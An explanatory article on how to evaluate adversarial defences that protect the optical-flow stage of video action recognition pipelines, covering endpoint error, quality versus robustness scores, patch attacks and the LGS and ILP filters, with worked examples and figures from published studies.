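# Evaluating adversarial defences on sub-components of machine learning pipelines

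## What does it mean to defend one part of a machine learning pipeline?

An adversarial defence is a method for keeping a machine learning model's output reliable when someone has deliberately altered the input to make the model fail. Early research on such attacks dealt mainly with image classifiers, where one network takes a picture and returns a label. Many working systems chain several models together, and a defence often protects only one of them.

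A *pipeline* is a system in which the output of one stage is the input of the next. A pipeline with two stages, G and then H, computes H(G(x)) on an input x. G is *upstream* of H, and H is *downstream* of G. A *component* is a stage that has its own input, output and measure of error. The measure of error matters most here because it lets an engineer check whether G works without looking at H.

### The running example: recognising actions from motion

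Video action recognition is the task of naming what people are doing in a clip, such as pole vaulting or brushing their teeth. *Adversarially Robust Video Perception by Seeing Motion* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2022) uses a recogniser with the two-stage form. The first stage, G, is RAFT, a neural network that estimates the optical flow between each pair of neighbouring frames, so a clip of T frames yields T−1 flow fields. The second stage, H, is I3D, a video classifier that takes the stack of flow fields and returns a probability for every action on its list.

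*Optical flow* is the apparent motion of every pixel between two video frames, given as a field of 2D vectors. If a ball moves five pixels to the right while the camera stays still, the pixels on the ball get the vector (5, 0) and the background pixels get (0, 0). The motion is called "apparent" because it is measured in the picture, so a sticker on the windscreen of a moving car has zero flow if it stays at the same place in the picture.

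Computing optical flow separately can make a classifier more accurate than leaving it to work out motion from raw frames. *Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Action Recognition in Videos* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) compared the two approaches on UCF-101, a collection of about 13,000 clips showing 101 kinds of action. A network trained from scratch on optical flow classified 81.0% of test clips correctly, compared with 56.4% for one trained from scratch on stacks of raw frames.

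Their full design runs two networks side by side and then merges their class scores. The appearance stream classifies the action from a still frame, where the objects often indicate the action. The flow stream takes ten consecutive flow fields, stacked as 20 channels (horizontal and vertical motion for each). Averaged over the three standard splits of UCF-101, accuracy was 73.0% for the appearance stream alone, 83.7% for the flow stream alone, and 88.0% for the best combination. *SMART-Vision* (2025), a survey, calls this design a turning point and uses "two-stream" for any recogniser that learns appearance and motion separately.

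H(G(x)) describes all of Zhang and colleagues' system, but only the motion half of a two-stream recogniser. The recogniser also has a second route from the frames to the answer that does not pass through G.

### Measuring the error of a flow field

The standard measure is the *endpoint error* (EPE), the average length, in pixels, of the difference between two flow fields. For fields f and g over N pixels:

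$$\mathrm{EPE}(f, g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f_i - g_i \rVert_2$$

For example, the true flow in a three-pixel image might be (2, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1), while an estimator returns (2, 0), (3, 4) and (1, 2). The differences are (0, 0), (3, 4) and (0, 1), with lengths 0, 5 and 1. The end-point error (EPE) is the mean of these lengths, (0 + 5 + 1) / 3 = 2 pixels. The middle pixel accounts for five sixths of the total error, but this can't be seen from the average.

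### How an attacker corrupts a component

An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has changed, usually slightly, to make the model's output wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes this as an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes the input without changing the trained model.

Attackers usually find such a change by adapting the method used to train the network. In training, an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to lower the error. The attacker instead holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the error, following the *gradient*, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel increases the error fastest. An *attack budget*, written ε, limits the total change so that the attacker can't replace the video with another.

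The perturbation budget matters more for optical flow than for classification. Researchers can ask how small a change is needed to flip a classifier's label, but optical flow has no label to flip. In *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022) therefore define a strong attack as the most destructive one within a fixed budget. In their experiments on RAFT, changing colour values by 5% on average erased the predicted motion.

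In a pipeline, the attacker also has to choose which output to corrupt. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) describes an attack on G that uses ten gradient steps to maximise the EPE of the estimated flow within the attack budget. Zhang and colleagues' attack targets the pipeline's final output instead, maximising the classification error of H(G(x + δ)), where δ is the change to the frames. Its objective contains no term for flow, but they found that it also corrupted the flow.

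An *adversarial patch* is a small image region that an attacker has optimised to corrupt a model's output wherever the patch appears in the scene. The attack is limited by area, so the attacker may change a few pixels by any amount but must leave the rest alone. Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Optical Flow*, built the first patches against flow networks. They pasted a patch into both frames at random positions, with small random changes in rotation and scale, and optimised it to reverse the direction of the estimated flow. Against FlowNetC, an early flow network, a patch covering 0.53% of the image disturbed the flow over about half of it. They also printed a patch and placed it in real scenes, which makes this kind of attack a practical concern. Researchers are still studying other physical attacks, for example in *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow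 Estimation Networks* (2026).

What the attacker knows also matters. A *white-box* attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the network's weights, and can compute gradients through it, while a *black-box* attacker lacks that access. In NIST's taxonomy, a black-box evasion attacker queries the system with chosen inputs and observes the predictions. Ranjan and colleagues use the term slightly differently, for a patch optimised on two networks and then tried on others. Such a patch can do as much harm as one optimised for the network under attack. It raised FlowNetC's error against the true flow from 14.56 to 86.12 pixels, although FlowNetC was not used to make it.

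The same patch hardly changed the output of two classical flow methods, which solve an optimisation problem for each frame pair instead of running a trained network. Nobody had optimised the patch against those methods, however, so they may be less safe than this result suggests. Simonyan and Zisserman computed their flow with a classical method. Zhang and colleagues chose a neural estimator for its speed and accuracy, but this brings the weaknesses of neural networks into the upstream stage.

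### Quality and robustness are separate scores

Evaluating a flow estimator under attack requires two numbers. *Quality* is the end-point error (EPE) between the component's prediction on unattacked inputs and the true flow. The *robustness value* is the EPE between its predictions before and after the attack. Lower is better for both, so a high robustness value means a fragile model.

Suppose all three pixels of a tiny image truly move by (4, 0). Estimator A is broken and returns (0, 0) for every pixel of every video. Its quality is a poor 4 pixels, but its robustness value is a perfect 0 because no attack can change its output. Estimator B returns exactly (4, 0) for every pixel on the clean frames, so its quality is 0. Under attack it returns (−2, 0), (4, 0) and (4, 3). These predictions differ from the clean ones by 6, 0 and 3 pixels, so its robustness value is the average, 3. Someone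 who saw only the robustness values would therefore choose A, the broken estimator.

*RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how flow and related models cope with noise, blur and bad weather, gives the same constant-output model as a reason for keeping the two scores separate. Schmalfuss and colleagues add a more practical reason. Scoring an attacked prediction against the truth requires the true flow of the attacked frames, which is unknown when the change is spread over the whole image.

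Real networks also show the split. In *Detection Defenses*, Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2023) measured the robustness of several undefended estimators on KITTI, a set of driving scenes, using patches optimised against each network. They excluded the patch's own pixels from the robustness value because it is debatable what flow an estimator should report there.

| Undefended network | Quality (EPE, pixels) | Robustness value under patch attack (pixels) |
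|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 15.42 | 73.74 |
| SpyNet | 24.03 | 1.48 |
| RAFT | 0.63 | 0.33 |

SpyNet is the least accurate of the three networks on clean frames, but an adversarial patch barely changes its output. FlowNetC is more accurate on clean frames, but its output degrades badly under attack. RAFT is both accurate and robust, so a network doesn't have to trade one for the other.

Whether RAFT is more robust than SpyNet depends on the attack. Schmalfuss and colleagues compared patches with faint perturbations spread across the whole image, set so that both altered a similar amount of information per frame. The patch changed RAFT's flow by 0.76 pixels and SpyNet's by 1.38, while the image-wide perturbation changed RAFT's by 3.52 and SpyNet's by 2.25. A robustness value is specific to both the model and the attack, so it means little if the attack isn't named.

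### Where a defence can sit

There are four places to intervene if the aim is to protect G.

The first is the input, where a filter D processes the frames before they reach the flow estimator, so the system becomes H(G(D(x))). Filters against patches commonly follow a detect-and-remove scheme, in which they locate suspicious pixels and blank, smooth or repaint them. Researchers have applied two such filters to optical flow, Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) and Inpainting with Laplacian Prior (ILP). Input filters are attractive because they leave G and H unchanged.

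Developers can also retrain the component. In *adversarial training*, they generate attacked inputs and train the network to give the right output on them. Zhang and colleagues point out that, for video, developers have to anticipate the kind of attack, and that training on attacked video takes far more computation than ordinary training, which already takes a lot.

Developers can also change the architecture. FlowNetC is fragile partly because of its limited field of vision, so FlowNetCRobust was redesigned with a wider one. Scheurer and colleagues found that the redesign improved the robustness value under patch attack from 73.74 to 1.78 and the quality value from 15.42 to 11.10 (lower is better for both).

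Finally, a defence can check the output. Estimated flow can be tested against the video because, if the vectors are right, shifting the pixels of the second frame back along them should roughly reproduce the first frame. Zhang and colleagues measure the mismatch and then adjust the input frames, in small steps and within a limit, until the mismatch shrinks. The limit is needed because frames of one uniform colour would match each other perfectly, and an unrestricted correction could drift towards them and erase the video's content.

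These options can overlap, since the last one checks the output but makes its correction at the input. Whichever a developer chooses, the result is in effect a new component. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that the old scores no longer apply, and that quality and robustness must both be measured on the estimator with its defence switched on. A filter that repaints parts of a frame may also repaint parts that were fine, which makes the flow worse on videos that nobody attacked. The attack needs updating as well, since an attacker who knows about the defence can design around it.

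Suppose a team puts a filter in front of G, attacks the system with patches, and reports only that the recogniser labels many more of the attacked clips correctly with the filter than without it. This result is about final labels, for one classifier and one kind of attack. The team built the filter to protect the flow estimator, however, and to show that the estimator now resists patches, they would have to report the error in its flow vectors, measured in pixels. The labels may have improved because the flow did. But H may also tolerate bad flow, and the appearance stream in a two-stream recogniser can get most clips right with no flow at all. Scheurer and colleagues say that such an evaluation entangles how well the defence works with how sensitive the full system is to the protected component.

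## Why can a good result for the whole system mislead about the part that was defended?

A defence changes the component's error, and the downstream stage then turns that change into higher or lower final accuracy for the pipeline. Scheurer and colleagues call these two effects "entangled". They want teams to test defences on the protected part, "not only on the full method".

A little algebra shows why final accuracy can't separate the two effects. Let e₀ be the flow error under attack without the defence, and e₁ the error with it. Let s(e) be the share of clips that the classifier labels correctly when the flow error is e. The change in accuracy is then

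$$\Delta A = s(e_1) - s(e_0) \approx s'(e_0)\,(e_1 - e_0)$$

where the approximation holds for small changes. The slope s′ is the classifier's sensitivity to flow error, and the bracket is what the defence did to the flow. Suppose accuracy rises by 10 points. If the classifier loses 10 points for every pixel of flow error, the defence has removed one pixel. If it loses only 1 point per pixel, the defence has removed ten. This is one equation with two unknowns, and the only way out is to measure one of them separately.

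### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A tolerant classifier labels every clip correctly while the flow error stays below 5 pixels, and gets every clip wrong above that. A strict classifier does the same with a limit of 1 pixel. Defence A cuts the flow error under attack from 20 pixels to 4. Defence B raises the error from 0.3 pixels to 1.5.

| | Flow error under attack (pixels) | Accuracy with the tolerant classifier | Accuracy with the strict classifier |
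|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 20 → 4 | 0% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Defence B | 0.3 → 1.5 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 0% |

Defence A looks perfect with the tolerant classifier, although the flow is still wrong by 4 pixels on average. Someone who reused the defended estimator to judge how fast a pedestrian is crossing the road would get an inaccurate speed. The same defence looks useless with the strict classifier, even though it removed four fifths of the error.

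Defence B multiplies the error by five, so it isn't worth installing. A team with the tolerant classifier would still see no drop in the system's performance. The example is plausible, since Scheurer and colleagues later measured increases of about this size when they put LGS or ILP in front of RAFT.

The same problem arises with any real classifier whose accuracy curve has a flat stretch, even though real classifiers don't fail all at once at a fixed limit. Changes in flow error along that stretch don't change the labels.

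### What distorts the final accuracy, and in which direction

A downstream stage that tolerates errors usually hides the damage done by a bad defence, making the defence look better than it is. It can also hide a real improvement, such as the cut from 4 pixels to 0.5 in the example. The system's result exaggerates an improvement only when the error falls below the classifier's limit, and then a modest repair can look like a complete one.

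In a two-stream recogniser, the appearance stream may largely determine the decision. In Simonyan and Zisserman's recogniser, removing the flow stream would have lowered accuracy by only about 15 points. Corrupted flow can lower accuracy more than that, because the flow stream then adds support for a wrong action instead of adding nothing. Even so, the appearance stream shrinks the measured effect of a flow defence, whether the defence helps or harms. It also raises accuracy under attack, which makes the flow estimator look more robust than it is.

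A less obvious problem arises if the filter cleans the frames before they reach either stream. Removing a patch may then help the appearance stream recognise the scene, and the resulting gain in accuracy would be wrongly attributed to the flow defence.

An attack can also have little effect on the final labels. If the undefended system still labels 85% of the attacked clips correctly, the defended system will probably score about 85% too, even if the filter does nothing. A report that gives only the defended figure then overstates the defence. This can happen even when the attack badly damages the flow, if the damage is in parts of the picture that hardly affect the label.

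Errors in two stages sometimes cancel. For example, a classifier might label a clip "running" when the person's flow exceeds 3 pixels per frame and "walking" otherwise. A slow runner moves 2.8 pixels per frame, so accurate flow produces the wrong label. A defence that overestimates all motion by half a pixel turns 2.8 into 3.3, which produces the right label. This defence makes the flow worse but raises the classifier's accuracy, and a defence that restored the exact flow would score lower. The system's accuracy can overstate or understate the quality of the flow, and the team cannot predict which from the labels alone.

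The last distortion comes from the attacker's side. To attack the final label, the attacker's optimiser needs the derivative of the loss L with respect to the frames x, which is a product over the whole chain:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial H}\cdot\frac{\partial H}{\partial G}\cdot\frac{\partial G}{\partial D}\cdot\frac{\partial D}{\partial x}$$

Here D, G and H stand for the outputs of the filter, the flow estimator and the classifier. If any factor is zero, the whole product is zero and the optimiser has no direction to follow. The attack then fails and the system looks robust, an effect called gradient masking. This bias always favours the defence. Attacking the flow directly removes the classifier's factor from the product, but the filter's factor remains and must be handled separately.

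### Flow accuracy and recognition accuracy come apart

None of this would matter much if action classifiers responded strongly and steadily to the quality of their flow. Sevilla-Lara, Liao and colleagues (2017) tested whether they do in *On the Integration of Optical Flow and Action Recognition*. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the flow stream of Temporal Segment Networks, a two-stream recogniser, on the output of each of six flow methods, including FlowNet and SpyNet. They left out the appearance stream, which could have masked the effect. They compared each copy's accuracy on UCF-101 with its flow method's EPE, which was measured on standard flow benchmarks because the true flow in UCF-101's clips is unknown.

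The correlation was weak. A method called LDOF had a relatively large EPE and still gave the best recognition accuracy of the six.

This is partly because EPE averages over the whole image, while the classifier gets most of its information from particular places. One of the benchmarks, Sintel, records how fast each pixel moves and how far it is from a motion boundary, such as the edge of a moving arm. Recognition accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with flow accuracy on pixels that moved less than 10 pixels, and 0.72 with flow accuracy within 10 pixels of a boundary. It had no correlation with flow accuracy on fast-moving pixels, though Sevilla-Lara and colleagues point out that all six methods may be too poor at fast motion for the comparison to be meaningful.

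The exact correlations shouldn't carry much weight because they come from only six methods. However, a second experiment supports the same conclusion. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues held the classifier fixed and trained two flow networks further to reduce classification errors instead of EPE.

| Flow network | Recognition accuracy before → after | EPE on Sintel before → after (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
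| FlowNet | 56.86% → 59.41% | 8.552 → 8.654 |
| SpyNet | 80.91% → 81.47% | 10.715 → 10.719 |

Recognition improved while the flow got very slightly worse by the usual measure. In both networks, the flow changed about seven times as much on pixels showing people as on other pixels, and nearly six times as much near the edges of people as elsewhere.

The formula is even less reliable for a defended pipeline because it treats accuracy as a function of the average flow error (EPE), and two flow fields with the same average error can lead to quite different labels. A filter that smears the outline of a swimmer's arm might barely change the EPE but make many labels wrong, while one that ruins the flow on a distant wall might raise the EPE a lot and affect few labels.

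The weak correlation that Sevilla-Lara and colleagues found may overstate how well a classifier tolerates a patch attack. In their experiments, each classifier could adapt to the usual mistakes of its flow method. A classifier in a working system cannot adapt in this way when a patch suddenly corrupts its input.

They also tested what the classifier was getting from the flow, if not accurate motion. They first shuffled the flow fields within blocks of five, which destroys the path of a movement over time. Accuracy fell only from 86.85% to 78.64%. They then shuffled the frames before computing the flow, so the vectors generally no longer described the physical motion. The classifier still classified 59.55% of clips correctly, compared with about 1% for guessing.

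They answer that flow shows the shapes of moving things but ignores colour and texture. When they recoloured the videos with random colour maps, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 85.43% to 34.23%, while the flow classifier's fell by less than 3 points. Ilic, Pock and Wildes (2022), in *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?*, found more direct evidence of shape in flow. They trained an image classifier on single flow fields rather than sequences, and it picked the right action out of 101 in 29.4% of cases.

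### How far classifiers can get without motion

Raw frames contain many clues besides motion. In *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran 1,900 clips from Kinetics-400, a large collection of action videos, through four video networks that work without computed flow. They kept only clips that all four networks classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Then they froze each video by replacing all its frames with copies of one. The networks still classified between 62.3% and 69.4% of the frozen videos correctly. Shuffling the frames reduced accuracy less than freezing them did.

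The selection probably favours clips with strong visual clues, which would inflate these figures. To check the cause, Hwang and colleagues made synthetic videos of a simple shape moving over a patterned background, with eight classes. When the background, the shape and the direction of motion all indicated the class, the network still performed well under shuffling. When only the direction of motion did, accuracy under full shuffling fell to 28.7%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The network could therefore learn from motion, and relied on it when no other clue indicated the class.

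Hwang and colleagues then used this tolerance to build a defence. Their method reorders short groups of frames before classification, repeats this ten times and combines the results. It raised the accuracy of a version of I3D that reads raw frames from 0.3% to 94.1% under a standard attack, and lowered accuracy on clean clips by only 2.3 points.

But the attack did not account for the shuffling. Averaging the attacker's gradients over many random shuffles reduced the defended accuracy to 0.6%. With the same averaging, an attack that altered a single frame left it at 96.9%. The defence can therefore look almost worthless or almost perfect on the same classifier, depending on which attack the report includes.

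The small drop in accuracy on clean clips also depends on the classifier. If the frames were shuffled before reaching a flow estimator, the flow would no longer describe the motion in the original video, which would be a serious defect in a motion estimator. Shuffling hardly affects I3D because I3D can use the content of the frames. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues' flow classifier lost 27 points when they shuffled the frames first. The two teams shuffled differently, so the comparison is rough, but it gives some idea of how much the effect of the same kind of damage can vary with the stage downstream.

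Shuffling is a limited test because every frame keeps its content. Ilic and colleagues removed the content instead. They started each video with a frame of random coloured noise, used RAFT to estimate the flow in the original UCF-101 clip, and moved the noise along that flow. The action is visible only when the video plays, and the image classifier scored 1.1% on single frames, no better than guessing.

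Eleven existing video architectures, trained and tested on both kinds of video, were on average about 30 points less accurate on the noise videos. A transformer called MViT fell from 82.9% to 39.8%. I3D with optical flow input lost only about 10 points, from 54.5% to 44.4%, but it was also among the weakest on ordinary video. On a version with five actions, ten human volunteers scored 98.9% on ordinary clips and 89.8% on noise, while the best existing network scored 71.5% on noise.

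Their own design added a RAFT flow stream to one of the stronger networks, X3D, and reached 85.7% accuracy on ordinary clips and 73.9% on noise. When they replaced the flow with a second copy of the raw frames, accuracy fell by 10.6 points on ordinary clips and 30.7 points on noise. The same flow estimator therefore contributed about three times as much to accuracy on noise as on ordinary clips. The noise videos may favour this design somewhat, since RAFT both moved the noise and supplied the flow.

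### Whether newer models depend more on motion

Ilic and colleagues trained their networks on the noise videos, so they measured what a network can learn to do with motion. A network trained on ordinary clips may not use motion at all. Kumar and Giese (2026), in *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, addressed this by training people and models on ordinary video only. Their 22 participants scored 84.0% on the five-action noise videos and 78.7% on a harder version made of sparse dots. Current video classifiers lost far more accuracy. Kumar and Giese also built a two-stream model and removed its parts in turn. The motion stream was critical for the noise and dot videos, while the appearance stream improved performance on ordinary ones.

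The networks often use the background instead. Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025), in *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, tested TimeSformer, a video transformer that classified 91.8% of UCF-101 clips correctly. It kept 69.2% of that accuracy when the people were painted out, but only 28.9% when just the people were visible, against a plain colour. Plain backgrounds look nothing like the training videos, so the second figure probably understates how much the model uses the people.

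That explanation doesn't apply to the first figure. Kobayashi and colleagues also identified thirteen UCF-101 actions that people find hard to recognise without seeing several frames. TimeSformer kept 79.4% of its accuracy on these actions with nobody in the picture, even though one would expect the background to help less with them.

*SemanticMoments* (2026) attributes two-path networks' reliance on appearance to the training labels. Developers train both paths to predict the same action names, which often go with particular objects or places. A kitchen, for example, is good evidence of cooking even if the optical flow is nonsense. The appearance path therefore predicts the labels more reliably, and the network learns to rely on it.

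The design of the downstream stage also matters. In *Improving action classification with brain-inspired deep networks*, Aglinskas and Anzellotti (2025) added the same kind of optical flow to two recognisers. One processed whole frames, while the other had separate streams for the person's body and the background. Training penalised errors in each stream separately, so neither could rely on the other.

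| Recogniser | Whole video: without flow → with flow | Body only: without flow → with flow |
|---|---|---|
| Whole frames | 52.50% → 57.50% | 20.00% → 22.50% |
| Separate body and background streams | 66.25% → 75.00% | 62.50% → 73.75% |

Random guessing would score 20%, because the scoring used five possible answers. On whole videos, flow contributed 5 points to one recogniser's score and 8.75 to the other's. All the network scores are multiples of 1.25 points, which suggests a test set of about 80 clips, so the difference between the two recognisers may be only three clips. The difference on body-only videos, 2.5 points against 11.25, is harder to attribute to chance.

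Recognisers do sometimes need good flow. *A Heterogeneous Two-Stream Framework for Video Action Recognition with Comparative Fusion Analysis* (2026) reports a flow stream whose accuracy plateaued, and attributes this partly to compression damage in the video files, which degraded the flow. In such a system, a defence that degraded the flow further might well affect the predicted labels.

Much recent video research has moved to large models that answer questions about a clip. These models have no separate flow estimator, so they aren't examples of the pipeline in question, but their results show how little many video tests depend on motion. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found that the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed stable when the frames were out of order. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and many more benchmarks. Across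 51 benchmarks, models given shuffled frames kept a median of 96% of their accuracy on the full video. On six of the 15 benchmarks it examined that are presented as tests of reasoning about time, the models kept more than 90% of that accuracy.

A stable score after shuffling doesn't prove that a model ignores time altogether. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) points out that physical evidence in the frames can reveal their order. If one frame shows a whole egg and another a broken one, a viewer can tell which came first. The same objection applies to Hwang and colleagues' shuffled clips, but not to their frozen ones.

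Some tests do depend on frame order. *TimeBlind* (2026) is a benchmark designed so that still images and language habits aren't enough to answer its questions. Given shuffled frames, GPT-5 answered 49.6% of the individual questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve, and scored 3.0% on the benchmark's stricter measure. If a filter scrambled the motion in a video, scores on most of the benchmarks that Song and colleagues shuffled would barely drop, while a test built like *TimeBlind* would clearly show the damage.

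## How were defences for optical flow tested inside action recognition?

Two attacks gave researchers a reason to defend optical flow. In 2018, one team attacked an action recogniser through its flow estimator and counted the recogniser's wrong labels. In 2019, another team attacked flow estimators alone and measured the error in their vectors. Researchers mostly judged the defences that followed by how often the action recogniser gave the wrong label.

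### An attack measured by labels

In *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*, Inkawhich et al. (2018) attacked the motion stream of a two-stream recogniser. The upstream stage, a neural flow estimator called FlowNet2, turned 11 video frames into ten flow fields, which a ResNet-152 image classifier then labelled. They needed a neural estimator because the attack follows gradients back to the pixels, and classical flow algorithms are hard to differentiate.

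Every frame except the first and last belongs to two flow fields, so a change to one frame alters both. If C is the classification error, iₙ is frame n and Xₙ is the flow from frame n to frame n+1, the gradient for a middle frame adds up its effects through both fields:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial i_n} = \sum_{m \in \{n-1,\, n\}} \frac{\partial C}{\partial X_m}\cdot\frac{\partial X_m}{\partial i_n}$$

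The simplest version of the attack computes these gradients once and shifts every pixel of every frame by the budget ε, in whichever direction raises the error. A sparser version changes one frame at a time, starting with the frame that has the largest average gradient, and stops when the predicted label becomes wrong. The strongest version also recalculates the gradients after changing each frame.

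On UCF-101, the classifier labelled 74.01% of the unattacked 11-frame stacks correctly. With the smallest budget tested, the one-step attack cut this to 25.74% and the recalculating attack cut it to 3.80%. When the recalculating attack succeeded, it changed only about three of the 11 frames on average, and over 40% of its successes across all budgets required changing only one frame.

Inkawhich and colleagues left out the appearance stream. They argued that an attacker who fools the motion stream has compromised the whole recogniser, but they didn't test a recogniser with both streams. They also didn't measure how far FlowNet2's output moved. The attack may have badly distorted the flow, or it may have made small changes that were enough to make the classifier choose the wrong action. Accuracy would fall in either case, but a developer would want to protect the flow estimator in the first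 case and the classifier in the second.

They then tested the altered videos on recognisers that used two classical flow methods, TV-L1 and Farnebäck. The smallest budget had little effect, but the one-step attack with the largest budget reduced accuracy from 69.61% to 29.76% with TV-L1 and from 68.94% to 28.01% with Farnebäck. Classical flow is therefore not a safe defence against noise spread over whole frames, even though other classical methods had withstood a patch.

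### An attack measured by flow error

Ranjan and colleagues had no classifier in their experiments. They optimised the patch p to minimise the cosine of the angle between the flow f on clean frames and the flow f̃ on frames with the patch:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_p \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f \cdot \tilde{f}}{\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert\tilde{f}\rVert}\right]$$

The average runs over frame pairs and the patch's position, rotation and scale. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and −1 when the patch has reversed the motion. They used the network's own prediction on the clean frames as f, so they could train on about 32,000 unlabelled driving frames instead of the 200 with known flow.

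The cosine loss ignores the length of the flow vectors, so a patch that made every vector ten times longer would cause a huge end-point error (EPE) without lowering the loss. A patch optimised directly for EPE might therefore do more damage than one optimised for the cosine loss.

They optimised a separate set of patches for each of five networks and measured the EPE against the true flow on KITTI.

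| Network | No patch | Patch of 0.1% of the image | 0.5% | 2.1% | 4.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 14.56 | 29.07 | 40.27 | 82.41 | 95.32 |
| FlowNet2 | 11.90 | 17.04 | 24.42 | 38.57 | 59.58 |
| SpyNet | 20.26 | 20.59 | 21.00 | 21.22 | 21.00 |
| PWC-Net | 11.03 | 11.37 | 11.50 | 11.86 | 12.52 |
| Back2Future | 17.49 | 18.04 | 18.24 | 18.73 | 18.43 |

FlowNetC and FlowNet2 are encoder-decoder networks, which compress the frames into a coarse summary and expand it into a full-size flow field. SpyNet, PWC-Net and Back2Future are spatial pyramid networks, which estimate motion on shrunken frames and then refine it at larger sizes. A patch covering a thousandth of the image doubled FlowNetC's error, while a patch with about 37 times the area raised PWC-Net's error by 13%.

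Most of the damage to FlowNetC's output was outside the patch. When Ranjan and colleagues tested a single patch on all the networks, FlowNetC's error was 86.12 pixels over the whole image and 80.69 pixels with the patch's area excluded.

To find out why, they pasted the patch onto an image of random noise and gave each network two identical copies. Nothing moves between identical frames, so the correct flow is zero everywhere. In FlowNetC, the patch's influence spread across the whole image as the encoder compressed it, and the decoder then amplified it. PWC-Net predicted large motion at its coarse levels even without the patch, but its finer levels largely corrected this error.

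The benefit of a patch defence therefore depends on the estimator. With the 2.1% patch, a perfect defence could remove about 68 pixels of error from FlowNetC but less than one pixel from PWC-Net. Even FlowNetC may not need a filter if developers adopt the redesign described earlier, proposed in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*.

### How LGS and ILP remove a patch

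Naseer, Khan and Porikli published LGS in 2019 as a defence for image classifiers. In 2020 Anand, Gokul and colleagues applied it to optical flow and proposed ILP as an improvement, in *Adversarial Patch Defense for Optical Flow Networks in Video Action Recognition*. Both filters rely on the abrupt changes of colour that adversarial patches tend to have.

Scheurer and colleagues set out both algorithms in a common notation. The filter begins by measuring how sharply the image I changes at each pixel. LGS uses first derivatives, which are large at an edge. ILP uses second derivatives, which are large where the slope itself changes, as in a fine checkerboard:

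$$G_{\text{LGS}} = \lVert \nabla I \rVert \qquad\qquad G_{\text{ILP}} = \lVert \Delta I \rVert$$

It then rescales the values so that the smallest in the image becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1:

$$\bar{G}_{i,j} = \frac{G_{i,j} - \min G}{\max G - \min G}$$

Next, the filter divides the image into overlapping square blocks. Scheurer and colleagues used blocks of 16 by 16 pixels that overlap by 8, so a pixel away from the border belongs to four blocks. The filter treats a block as suspicious if its gradients exceed a threshold t, which they set to 0.15. It marks every pixel in a suspicious block, even if the pixel's other three blocks are below the threshold. The result is a mask M, with 1 for marked pixels and 0 for the rest.

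They write the test as a sum over the block but describe t as relative to the distribution of gradients. A plain sum over 256 pixels would exceed 0.15 in almost any block with visible texture, so the example below uses the block's average.

ILP then checks each marked pixel again, and keeps it in the mask only if its own gradient is large enough:

$$M_{\text{ILP}} = M \odot \left[\, s_{\text{ILP}} \cdot \bar{G}_{\text{ILP}} > t_{\text{ILP}} \,\right]$$

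Here ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the bracket is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. With their settings of s = 15 and t = 0.5, a marked pixel stays in the mask if its rescaled gradient exceeds about 0.033.

The filters also differ in how they replace the marked pixels. LGS darkens them in proportion to their gradient:

$$I_{\text{LGS}} = \left(1 - \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}(b \cdot \bar{G} \odot M)\right) \odot I$$

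The clip caps values at 1, so with b = 15, a marked pixel goes completely black once its rescaled gradient reaches about 0.067. In practice, LGS therefore blackens most of a patch. ILP fills the area with Telea's inpainting algorithm, which spreads colours inwards from the area's edge.

### One row of pixels, worked by hand

This example uses a row of eight greyscale pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The road has a brightness of 0.5 and continues on both sides. A patch covers pixels 5 to 7. For simplicity, the blocks are four pixels long and overlap by two, so they cover pixels 1–4, 3–6 and 5–8. The first derivative is the difference between a pixel and the next one, and the second derivative compares a pixel with both neighbours.

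| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original brightness | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| First derivative, rescaled | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Brightness after LGS | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second derivative, rescaled | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Brightness after ILP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

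For LGS, the block averages are 0.125, 0.625 and 0.625. The last two exceed 0.15, so LGS marks pixels 3 to 8. Pixels 3 and 8 have no gradient, so they keep their brightness. Pixel 4 is road, but it turns black with the patch because it is next to it. LGS therefore replaces the patch with a black gap that has sharp edges.

For ILP, the block averages are 0.0625, 0.5 and about 0.69, so it marks the same six pixels. The second check unmarks pixel 3 because its gradient is 0. ILP then fills pixels 4 to 8 from the grey road on either side, which restores the row exactly only because the road is uniform. If a cyclist's wheel had been behind the patch, ILP would have filled the area with smooth colour.

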